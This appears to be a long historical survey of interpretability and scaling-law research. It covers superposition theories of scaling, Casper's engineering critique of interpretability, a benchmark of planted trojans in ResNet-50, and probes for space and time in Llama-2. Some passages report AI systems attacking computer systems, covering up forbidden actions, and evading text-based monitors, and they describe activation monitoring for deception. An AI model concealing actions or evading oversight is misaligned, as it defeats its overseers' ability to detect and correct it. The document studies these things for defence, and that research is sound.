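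Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, is a problem for both models. If skills followed the same law, α would be zero, and larger models would show no power-law improvement. In this case, the Geometry model gave an exponent of 0.34, which happens to match Chinchilla's. That experiment had more skills than dimensions, so the skills' directions overlapped, and the network could make some progress on more skills than it had room to keep separate.

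### Overlap as a cause of scaling

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) made this kind of overlap the main explanation. They studied superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) in a toy network trained to compress n features into m numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled how much superposition the network used by changing the weight decay, or reversing it so that small weights grow.

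In weak superposition, the network gives roughly the m most frequent features their own directions and ignores the rest. The loss is then the total frequency of the ignored features, the same sum as in the quantization model. It falls as 1/m^α if the frequencies follow a power law, and doesn't follow a power law otherwise.

In strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference between them. To see how interference depends on width, take one direction of length 1 and choose another at random. The squares of the second direction's m coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/m. If we turn the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them, the overlap is just one of these coordinates. Therefore

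average of (overlap)² = 1/m

The typical overlap is 0.1 with 100 dimensions and 0.05 with 400. The toy network's loss depends on the square of the overlap, so quadrupling the width cuts the loss to a quarter.

Careful arrangement can't improve on this much. For ν directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

which approaches 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. For three directions in two dimensions the limit is 0.5, exactly the overlap in the earlier example of three features at equal angles.

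The toy network's loss fell approximately as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, fell exponentially or fell in a straight line. Only very uneven frequencies changed the exponent. The team summarized its results for power-law frequencies as

α_m ≈ the larger of 1 and 2α

They observed this rule but did not derive it. For α = 0, the quantization model predicts no power-law improvement, but strong superposition still gives an exponent of 1.

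Liu and colleagues also studied real models, treating each token as a feature and examining the output vectors that turn the final activation into scores. In four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), the average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss fell as a power of m with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and Chinchilla's results implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

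The overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, since random directions would give the same 1/m scaling. They also describe only the output vectors, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they don't identify what causes the loss to scale in the rest of the network. The exponent near 1 is more informative, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the exponent reflects both width and depth.

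Later work from Gore's group also limits the claim. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that below a critical width the toy network leaves some features out completely, even if all are equally frequent. It still represents more features than it has dimensions, but the loss hardly depends on width. Only above the critical width does the loss fall as 1/m. The critical width grows roughly as

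E × log(n/E)

where E is the average number of features active at once. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Superposition alone is therefore not enough for the 1/m law, and the network must be wide enough to represent everything. In another of the group's toy models, described in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the exponent was 1.30 ± 0.01, so even within this line of work it isn't always 1.

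### Depth, training time and the shape of a model

To separate the effect of depth from that of width, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each layer turns the vector in the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned it by similarly small angles for 99.6 percent of tokens. Deeper models turned it less at each layer, and successive updates had little in common.

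Many layers seem to make similar, noisy contributions whose errors partly cancel. If ℓ layers make independent errors, the error of their average falls as 1/√ℓ. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ, an exponent of 1. Toy networks that learned a smooth step-by-step process reached an exponent of about 3 after full training. A fit to about 200 results from Chinchilla models gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. The depth result supports averaging, but only imprecisely.

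Liu and colleagues allow for groups of layers with different functions, so GPT-J's method of addition need not contradict their explanation, even though some of its layers copy the numbers, others add them and others score the answers. In their view, extra depth mostly enlarges the groups, and the averaging happens within each one.

For training time, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, look to the softmax. To give one token a probability near 1, a model has to make the differences between its scores large. If β measures their size, the loss in the simplified model falls as 1/β, but the gradient weakens as 1/β². With training time τ,

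dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ τ^(1/3) and loss ∝ 1/τ^(1/3)

This requires sharply peaked probabilities but no power law in the data.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the three results. When a model sees each piece of data only once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, which gives

L = L∞ + c_D / D^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ

They argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that data and design change only the coefficients. Researchers should therefore study the coefficients, which determine the best shape for a model. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, and for a fixed number of them the loss is lowest when

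m / ℓ = c_m / (2c_ℓ)

Chinchilla's results put this ratio at about 64, though any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 percent. Llama-2-7B has a ratio of 128. At the best shape, a model with eight times the parameters is twice as wide and twice as deep. This halves both terms, so α_N is 1/3, close to Chinchilla's 0.34.

The formula fits several families of models well, but most of these fits use exponents fixed in advance, which makes them a weak test of universality. For Pythia, the width and depth terms are based on only six models. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

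### Scaling from the statistics of text

The main alternative explanation derives the exponents from the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict α_D from two exponents measured in a text collection, β and γ. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them as 1/n^β (this β is unrelated to the softmax). Uncertainty about the next token falls with the number n of context tokens the model sees, as 1/n^γ.

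In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the correlations is about 1/√D. A model can therefore detect a connection at distance n only if 1/n^β is larger than that, so the longest useful context grows as D^(1/(2β)). Putting this length into the law for uncertainty gives

α_D = γ / (2β)

The prediction is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Small transformers trained on the two collections matched these values well, though the predictions were not adjusted to fit the models' learning curves. Most of the MIT theories have not passed a test this demanding, but the test covers useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and the theory doesn't predict how loss depends on model size.

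| Explanation | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data or steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | α | α / (α + 1) |
| Domino model | α | α |
| Superposition, layer averaging and softmax | 1/3 at the best shape | 1/3 |
| Statistics of text | No prediction | γ / (2β) |

The quantization model assumes its power law of frequencies. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives one from percolation theory, which describes how randomly connected points form clusters. The derivation assumes that each cluster of data needs its own skill. At a critical density of connections, cluster sizes follow a power law with α = 1. Above that density, one huge cluster dominates and the idea of separate skills no longer fits. Brill leaves open how to convert the theory's measure of model size into a parameter count, so the theory can't yet be compared directly with Chinchilla.

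Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points whose structure contains no power laws. The loss still followed a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data, so scaling laws don't require power laws in the data. But when they trained transformers on language and simplified versions of it, the exponent for model size changed steadily with the complexity of the text, which is hard to reconcile with the view that exponents are the same for all data.

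Chinchilla's size exponent doesn't distinguish between the MIT theories, because an exponent of 1/3 and a quantization model with α = 0.34 give almost the same curve. A better test would be to train models of many widths, at a fixed depth, on texts with different feature frequencies. The exponent for width should change with α if models learn separate skills in order of frequency, but if strong superposition is the cause, it should stay near 1 until α passes about 1/2, with only the coefficient changing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes the related test of checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss responds to such changes.

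Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by the amount of text they had, while Liu and Gore think large models are limited by the number of training steps. Comparing training on new text with training on repeated text could help distinguish these explanations. If Liu and Gore are right, further passes over a large and varied collection should lower the loss about as much as the same number of steps on new text. Repetition should help much less if the limit is which correlations a model can detect in its sample.

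## 2023–2026: The demand that interpretability be useful to engineers

Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group has argued since 2022 that the main weakness of interpretability research is that it has produced many explanations of neural networks but few tools that engineers would use to find or fix a fault. A theory that predicts how a model's loss falls with its size, or an account of how a small network adds numbers, may not help anyone find out why a particular model fails.

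### A survey of 300 works

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 works, mainly on the inner structure of neural networks. Hadfield-Menell and Stephen Casper were coauthors. Casper was an MIT PhD student working with Hadfield-Menell, according to Daniel Filan's 2023 interview. The review sorts methods by the part of the network they explain, and by whether researchers use them during training to make the network easier to understand, or after training.

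| Part of the network | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Let weights specialize in particular tasks | Mask weights to find the ones a task needs |
| Neurons (single units) | Add new neurons for new tasks | Find or create inputs that excite a neuron, or delete it and watch the output |
| Subnetworks | Train with few connections or with separate modules | Trace the circuit that performs a task |
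| Representations | Train features to line up with single neurons | Train probes, find directions for concepts, compare networks |

Most of the MIT work described so far belongs in the right-hand column. For example, the work with beaker probes is about representations, and the work on the Clock is about a circuit.

Räuker and colleagues called the state of the field "largely unproductive", and put much of the blame on how researchers evaluate their methods. For example, a researcher might generate images that strongly excite one neuron, see that they look like dogs, and conclude that the neuron detects dogs. That conclusion is only a hypothesis until the researcher tests it, for instance by checking whether the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs. Räuker and colleagues also wanted researchers to put such findings to use, for example by designing an input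 that fools the network or editing the network to remove a bias.

They also complained that papers tend to show a method's best cases, often in toy models. They asked researchers to test methods on neurons or tasks picked at random, or picked by someone who wants the method to fail. They were also concerned about labour, because experts had needed many hours to explain some very simple subnetworks. The survey cites examples of these problems but doesn't count how many of the 300 works have them, so its description of cherry-picking as "pervasive" is a judgement based on wide reading of the literature.

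### Casper's argument

In February 2023, Casper began to publish *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve blog posts that develops this complaint. The core of the argument is roughly this:

1. The main reason to study a model's internals is to find and fix failures that ordinary tests miss.
2. An explanation of a network is only a hypothesis. It can be convincing and wrong, and there is usually no answer key to compare it with.
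3. The best check is to use the explanation for something: to predict what the network does with unfamiliar inputs, to change its behaviour in a planned way, or to replace it with a simpler program that does the same job.
4. A method that passes this check on toy tasks or selected examples may still fail on the models and behaviours that people care about.
5. Most published work offers only toy tasks, selected examples or the researchers' own impressions.

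Casper concludes that there is little evidence that most methods serve their main purpose, and that the field should compare them on practical tasks.

One of Casper's examples for the fourth premise concerns GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had studied how it completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives some milk to a person the model has to name. They proposed that the model finds all the names, drops any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left, in this case Mary. Casper tried a text in which Alice tells Bob about Charlie's birthday and the roller skates Charlie would like, after which Bob gives someone roller skates. Only Alice's name appears once, so under the proposed rule GPT-2 would answer "Alice", but it correctly answered "Charlie". Wang and colleagues may have been right about the sentences they studied,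 but their rule doesn't explain how the model handles the task in general.

The evidence for the fifth premise is thinner. Casper looked at the four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and judged that none tested its method in a way that would convince an engineer. The sample is small, Casper was the only judge, and one of the papers worked only with decision trees, not neural networks.

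Casper also criticized the work on modular addition by Nanda and colleagues, though he conceded that it left little doubt about how their network works. He objected that people already know how to add, which makes the network's method much easier to guess. Developers use neural networks for problems that nobody can write a program for, so researchers studying those networks don't have this advantage. The objection seems right, although most people would not have guessed the Pizza method.

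The MIT experiments on language models do better on the third premise than on the fourth. Li and colleagues changed what BART and T5 stored about a beaker, and the models' next instructions changed as expected. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar with the helix in GPT-J. Both experiments tested an explanation, but on tasks that the researchers chose and could already solve themselves.

Someone who wants to know how networks learn, regardless of practical use, can reject the first premise and therefore the conclusion. The disagreement with people who share Casper's aim is narrower. Casper accepts that exploratory work on toy models is necessary, but objects that it takes up most of the effort and that researchers seldom explain how it would lead to a tool.

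### Twelve planted flaws

The group then built a test of the kind it had asked for. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had suggested in 2021 planting flaws in a model to see whether interpretability tools help other people find them. Because the flaws are known in advance, the findings can be checked. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve flaws called trojans in ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a particular trigger appears in the image.

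| Type of flaw | Trigger | Example | How often the four flaws worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face turns anything into a bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin turns anything into ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that was already in the photograph | A fork turns anything into a cicada | 31–43% |

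To plant the flaws, the team trained the network further on data with a few wrong labels. They added a patch or style trigger to about one image in 3,000. For the natural features, they left the images unchanged and relabeled about one in 1,500. Half of the patch and style flaws affected a single class. For example, a green star made the network mistake a wallet for an orangutan but was meant to have no effect on other objects. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have shown that the classifier was slightly worse, but not why.

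The first tools they tested were saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. The team gave 16 of them photographs containing a patch trigger and measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the trigger's true position. They compared the results with those of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using any information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others did modestly better than it on average. The test was unrealistically easy, since someone looking for an unknown flaw would not normally have pictures of its trigger.

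Feature synthesis tools don't need such pictures, because they generate images that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them. The team tested seven existing tools and two new ones. Each tool produced 100 images per flaw, and the team kept the ten that worked best. For each tool, 100 people looked at these images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together, for a total of 1,000 participants.

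Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. With 100 people, the standard error at that level is about 3.3 points, so a tool needs to score roughly 19 percent on a given flaw before luck is an unlikely explanation. The best tools did much better than guessing on some flaws, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time overall. The combination of all nine did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool revealed the style triggers well. Images that excited neurons inside the network were less helpful than images that excited the output for the wrong class, which is discouraging for attempts to understand a network one neuron at a time.

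Three of the four most successful tools came from research on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a network. One of the new tools, called SNAFUE, works in three steps:

1. It generates artificial patches that fool the network.
2. It searches about 265,000 natural images for the 300 that produce the most similar activations inside the network.
3. It pastes these into test photographs and keeps the ten that raise the network's confidence in the wrong answer the most.

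The group also used SNAFUE to look for flaws that nobody had planted, in a smaller network of the same family. Adding a cat to an image, for instance, can make that network mistake a photocopier for a printer. For pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9 percent of the 50,000 natural patches worked at least half the time, compared with 10.4 percent of pieces cut from photographs of the target class itself. The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. The group tried to make clothing look like vehicles or other things found in traffic, a mistake that could matter for a car that has to notice pedestrians. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time.

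Casper and colleagues point out that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because networks learn the link between trigger and answer unusually strongly. The task was easier still because the tools were given the wrong answer that the trigger produced, and people chose from eight options. A success rate below one half under these conditions is strong evidence that the tools of 2023 were not ready for practical debugging. The benchmark provides less evidence about the kind of work Casper criticized most, because it included no circuit tracing and no language models.

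Nearly all of these tools need access to the network's weights. In 2024, Casper, Hadfield-Menell, Tegmark and others argued that outside auditors need it too, because an auditor who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs will miss too much. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for failures far more efficiently, examine the activations, and train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. They also wanted auditors to see documents about how the developer trained and tested the model. Such access increases the risk of leaks, for which they suggested technical and legal safeguards. The 2022 survey gives another reason for access to the weights: if a model behaves well in order to deceive, its behaviour alone can't reveal this. But access doesn't guarantee success, since the tools tested on the benchmark had full access and still missed most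 of the flaws.

### The reply from basic science

The best-known reply was to a different critic, Charbel-Raphaël (2023), whose *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* attacked the usual accounts of how this research would make AI safer. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought this was reason enough to pursue it, but he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

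This is a good argument against demanding a practical result from every paper. But its examples, electricity and astronomy, are selected from the most successful sciences in history. The argument also sets no time limit, so researchers could use it indefinitely to defend a programme that never produced a useful tool.

A reader who commented on Casper's first post argued that a lack of tools is no cause for concern if researchers have a clear plan and some of the parts it needs don't exist yet. Another commenter gave superposition as an example, saying that overlapping features make it very hard to trace circuits in a real language model, so it makes sense to solve that problem first. Such a plan is easier to judge than a general appeal to science because people can see whether it fails. The first commenter admitted that many people in the field had only a rough intuition that the work would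 be useful.

Some researchers also deny that usefulness is the field's main aim. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger said that he takes seriously the goal of reverse-engineering networks into algorithms, and that prediction and control are not the core of mechanistic interpretability.

Another advantage of toy systems is that researchers can check explanations of them more thoroughly than anyone can yet check an explanation of a whole language model. In the dispute over modular addition, for example, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined the MIT team's own Clock and Pizza networks and showed that the original interpretation was at least overstated. If a method gives misleading results on a network this small, researchers should know before they use it on a larger one. A method that passes such a test may still fail on larger networks, so passing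 is not evidence against Casper's fourth premise.

### The turn at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The two sides overlapped. Casper, Tegmark and Michaud co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. In August 2025, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were multiplying, but that people in the field were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

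By the end of that year, a leading industrial team had adopted much of the sceptics' position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure its progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had himself led the work on addition modulo 113, one of the most complete analyses of a toy network.

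In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's research on a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested. The researchers found that simple steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, worked better than complex methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, attempts to use sparse autoencoders, which map a model's features, for practical work like lie detection also generally did no better than simpler methods.

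A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities too. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team used to focus on a long-term effort to explain models completely, by splitting them into understandable components and describing how these interact, but now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey leads a team at Anthropic that, according to the research training programme MATS, audits the company's models by monitoring their activations for signs of deception, among other things.

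This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Lindsey's other reasons concern the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. The team has had more success translating activations into ordinary language, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

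These changes support Casper's main point. After years of trying the alternative, two of the largest teams in the field now choose their projects largely by the standard that the 2023 posts proposed. But their choices are judgements, and nobody has tested what the same effort would have achieved if it had gone into practical tools from the beginning. Several of Lindsey's reasons also depend on what models could do by 2026, so they don't show that the long-term programme was a mistake in 2023.

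Advocates of basic science can point out that the new tools grew out of earlier discoveries. Steering, for example, depends on the finding that models store many properties as directions. But it doesn't require anything close to a complete account of the network. This suggests that researchers need some basic understanding before they can build tools, but don't have to reverse-engineer the whole model first.

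Neither laboratory has presented its change as the end of basic research, and Lindsey's update keeps a place for the basic science of how models think and generalize. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson, had still described the hope of reading a network like a computer program. Features that share a crowded residual stream can appear connected even when the connection does nothing useful, which makes a model's weights hard to read. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to study these false connections, because until then they had no trained transformer in which they could point to specific examples. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field that November, listed pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current orientations. They consider it unsettled whether present methods can deal with the most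 serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

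## 2023: Finding maps and dates inside Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark asked whether a model trained only on text learns a coherent picture of the world or just a very large collection of word associations. They ran the names of places through Llama-2 and tried to read latitudes and longitudes from the activations, then did the same with dates for people, artworks and news headlines.

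### Six lists of names

The world places came from a database built on Wikipedia. Each had to have at least 5,000 page views over three years, so that it had probably appeared in the model's training data. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020, and the headlines come from the *New York Times* of the 2010s.

For each name, the researchers saved the residual stream from every layer at the last token, the first position where the model has processed the whole name. They rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" because otherwise the last token would often have been the name of a state.

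They then trained a separate probe for each layer. If A is the table of activations, with one row per name, and Y the table of true coordinates or dates, ridge regression chooses the weights W that minimize

|Y − AW|² + λ|W|²

The solution, where I is the identity matrix, is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

The second term penalises large weights, and the researchers chose its strength λ by cross-validation on the training names. They scored the probes on other names with

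R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The table gives the results at 60 percent of each model's depth.

| Dataset | Names | Linear probe, 7B | Linear probe, 70B | Nonlinear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
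| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe, an MLP with 256 units, scored at most 0.015 higher than the linear probe on the 70B model and did worse on three of the six datasets. A linear probe can therefore recover nearly all the information about place and date that the MLP can. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

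Asking the model for a place's coordinates before giving the name barely changed the probe's scores, so the information seems to be present whether or not the prompt calls for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name or writing it in capitals lowered the scores noticeably. For headlines, the probe did better on a full stop added at the end than on the last word, perhaps because the model summarises the sentence there.

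### Countries or coordinates

A model could produce these scores without storing any coordinates. Suppose it has one direction for "in France", another for "in Kenya", and so on. A linear probe can then learn

latitude ≈ sum over countries of (average latitude of the country) × (1 if the place is in it, otherwise 0)

This probe would put Paris and Marseille at the same latitude, about 46 degrees. The model would contribute only the list of countries, and the probe would learn the map from the coordinates in its training data.

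High scores don't rule this out. Barenholtz (2026) calculated in *World Properties without World Models* that guessing the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than the probe's score on the 70B model.

Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated the problem and tested for it by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. A probe that relies on separate country directions would have no useful weight for "in France" if it had never trained on a French place. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing would give 0.5. On the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out.

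The probe did much worse, but still far better than chance. It tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model has its own coordinates, and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. They called the evidence weak, because a hierarchy of broader categories could produce the same result. For instance, a direction for "in Western Europe" would put France near Spain and Germany even if the model stored no coordinates.

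In the same test on New York's boroughs, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, but this test is easier because the probe can interpolate between the centuries on either side.

Barenholtz made the test harder by holding out whole continents. Every representation in the study, including Llama-2-7B's, then did worse than guessing the average position. Barenholtz also held out a fifth of the historical figures at a time, in blocks of consecutive death years. R² for Llama-2-7B was 0.19, compared with 0.78 for a random split. These results are evidence against a single coordinate system that a probe can learn in one region and apply anywhere. They don't rule out a map that is accurate locally but curved or stretched overall, because a linear probe would extrapolate badly from that too.

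In another experiment, Barenholtz subtracted everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that country membership could predict linearly, then trained a new probe on what was left. The probe's overall R² was almost zero, as expected, but within countries its predictions still correlated with the true latitudes at 0.55 and the true longitudes at 0.53. The model therefore stores some information about where places are within a country, though this could be finer categories, such as provinces.

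Gurnee and Tegmark also tested probes on types of place left out of their training, such as natural landmarks. The probes still worked, with the error rising only from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that the same directions encode location for cities and lakes. They also trained probes on only the principal components, the few directions along which the activations vary most. Putting names in roughly the right order took far fewer components than predicting exact values. Position and date thus account for a fair amount of the variation in the activations, as one would expect if the model represents them explicitly.

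### Space and time neurons

These results don't show that Llama-2 uses the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons track location or date by themselves. One of them, L19.3610 (unit 3,610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B), has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, although it wasn't directly trained to track them.

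They tested this neuron with three prompts, one each about a song, a film and a book. Each prompt ended "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the decade. They held the neuron at a series of fixed values while the model read each prompt. In all three cases, changing the value was enough to change the model's most likely answer.

They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where each change most worsened the model's predictions. For one space neuron, the correct next word in several of these passages was "Europe", as in a sentence about "one of the oldest cities in". In the worst case, the probability of the correct word fell to about a seventh of its original value. For another, most of the missing tokens were part of a climate code, which makes sense because climate depends on latitude. The pattern was less clear for L19.3610, where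 only two of the ten missing tokens were digits of a year and most of the others belonged to titles or names.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses features of space and time. The intervention supports this claim for dates, though with only three examples. The evidence for places is weaker, because the lists show only the worst cases and switching a neuron off doesn't show that the model reads a position from it.

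Later experiments changed activations along directions instead of in single neurons. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) searched Llama-2-13B for directions that vary with the model's own answers about six properties, including birth year, latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations along them. Karl Popper was born in 1902, but pushing further and further along one direction made the model answer 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012. Pushing the other way gave 1882 and 1880. Other directions gave less orderly results. Along one of them, a moderate push backwards gave 1619 and a stronger one gave 1888.

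Whether an edit works also depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that ridge regression gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Suppose one component has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with birth year, and another hardly varies, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without the penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the component that hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.01.

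Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by taking the part of the model's activation for one person that lies along the probe's direction and patching it into the activation for another person. If the direction encodes birth year, the model should then give the first person's decade of birth. With an unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7 (in decades squared), the same as with no edit, even though this probe predicted birth years best. The error fell to 7.1 with a suitable penalty, and to 6.4 with a direction trained specifically to change the output.

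This supports Gurnee and Tegmark's choice of ridge regression, but they had chosen the penalty to make predictions accurate, which doesn't guarantee the best direction for an intervention. An error of 7.1 also means the answers were typically off by about 2.7 decades, so one direction at one layer controls only part of what the model writes.

### How much of the map is already in the text

Names themselves reveal something about places. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates and dates from nothing but sequences of two to four characters in each name. This gave an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.60 for historical figures, so part of the original scores needs no knowledge of the world. Garg measures what the model adds as

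(probe's R² − R² from spelling) / (1 − R² from spelling)

For world places this is 0.77 on the 70B model, so most of the world map doesn't come from spelling. For New York it is only 0.04. Place names there often contain boroughs and numbers, and spelling alone scores 0.33, within the margin of error of the model's 0.359.

Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. The New York result no longer supports this. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, which grouped activations for a grid of locations without using their coordinates. The groups did not divide the cities into regions coherent enough for useful geographic inference.

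A second simple source of information is which words appear near each other. Static word vectors, an older technique, give each word one fixed vector based on this alone. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and got an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles reached 0.79 and 0.80. On the same names, Llama-2-7B scored about 0.9 for places and 0.82 for years of death. Its typical error for places was about 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450. The article vectors had the advantage of coming from the right article even when places share a name, whereas Llama-2 has to infer which place a name refers to.

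Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics contain a map at all. They assume that how often two places or dates appear together, after allowing for how common each is, depends only on the distance between them:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

This fits the data on months and years well. The researchers prove that word vectors trained on such statistics vary as waves along the timeline or across the map, with the slowest waves accounting for the most variation. In the vectors for years, the slowest wave rises across most of the timeline, so it gives a rough date. Faster waves add detail, and a linear probe can combine the waves to recover the date. When the probe uses r components, its squared error falls roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map.

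The waves also explain why the representations are curved even though a linear probe can read them. The representations are robust because many words carry the same information. When the team removed the statistics on how often months appear together, the months still formed a circle, since words like "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered similar orderings without training a probe. They took texts such as State of the Union speeches, subtracted the vectors of some early ones from those of some late ones, and ranked the remaining texts along the resulting direction.

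These results weaken the contrast Gurnee and Tegmark drew between "superficial statistics" and representations of the real world. If nearby places appear together more often in text, a good summary of the statistics will contain a map. A map learned from word associations is still a map, although finding one is less surprising.

Models lay out some ordered quantities less neatly. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied three newer models from the Gemma-2 and Qwen3 families. The average activations for different columns of a table lay almost along a single line. The average activations for numbers of different orders of magnitude needed four or five dimensions and showed no clear progression, yet a linear probe could predict the magnitude with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69. A successful probe alone is therefore poor evidence that a model arranges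 a quantity in order.

### A map and a world model

Gurnee announced "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2" (reproduced in the New Savanna blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?*, 2023). In the first version of the paper, Gurnee and Tegmark went further and claimed "literal world models", a phrase that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted and attacked in *muddles about models*. In the version published in 2024, they claimed only the "basic ingredients of a world model".

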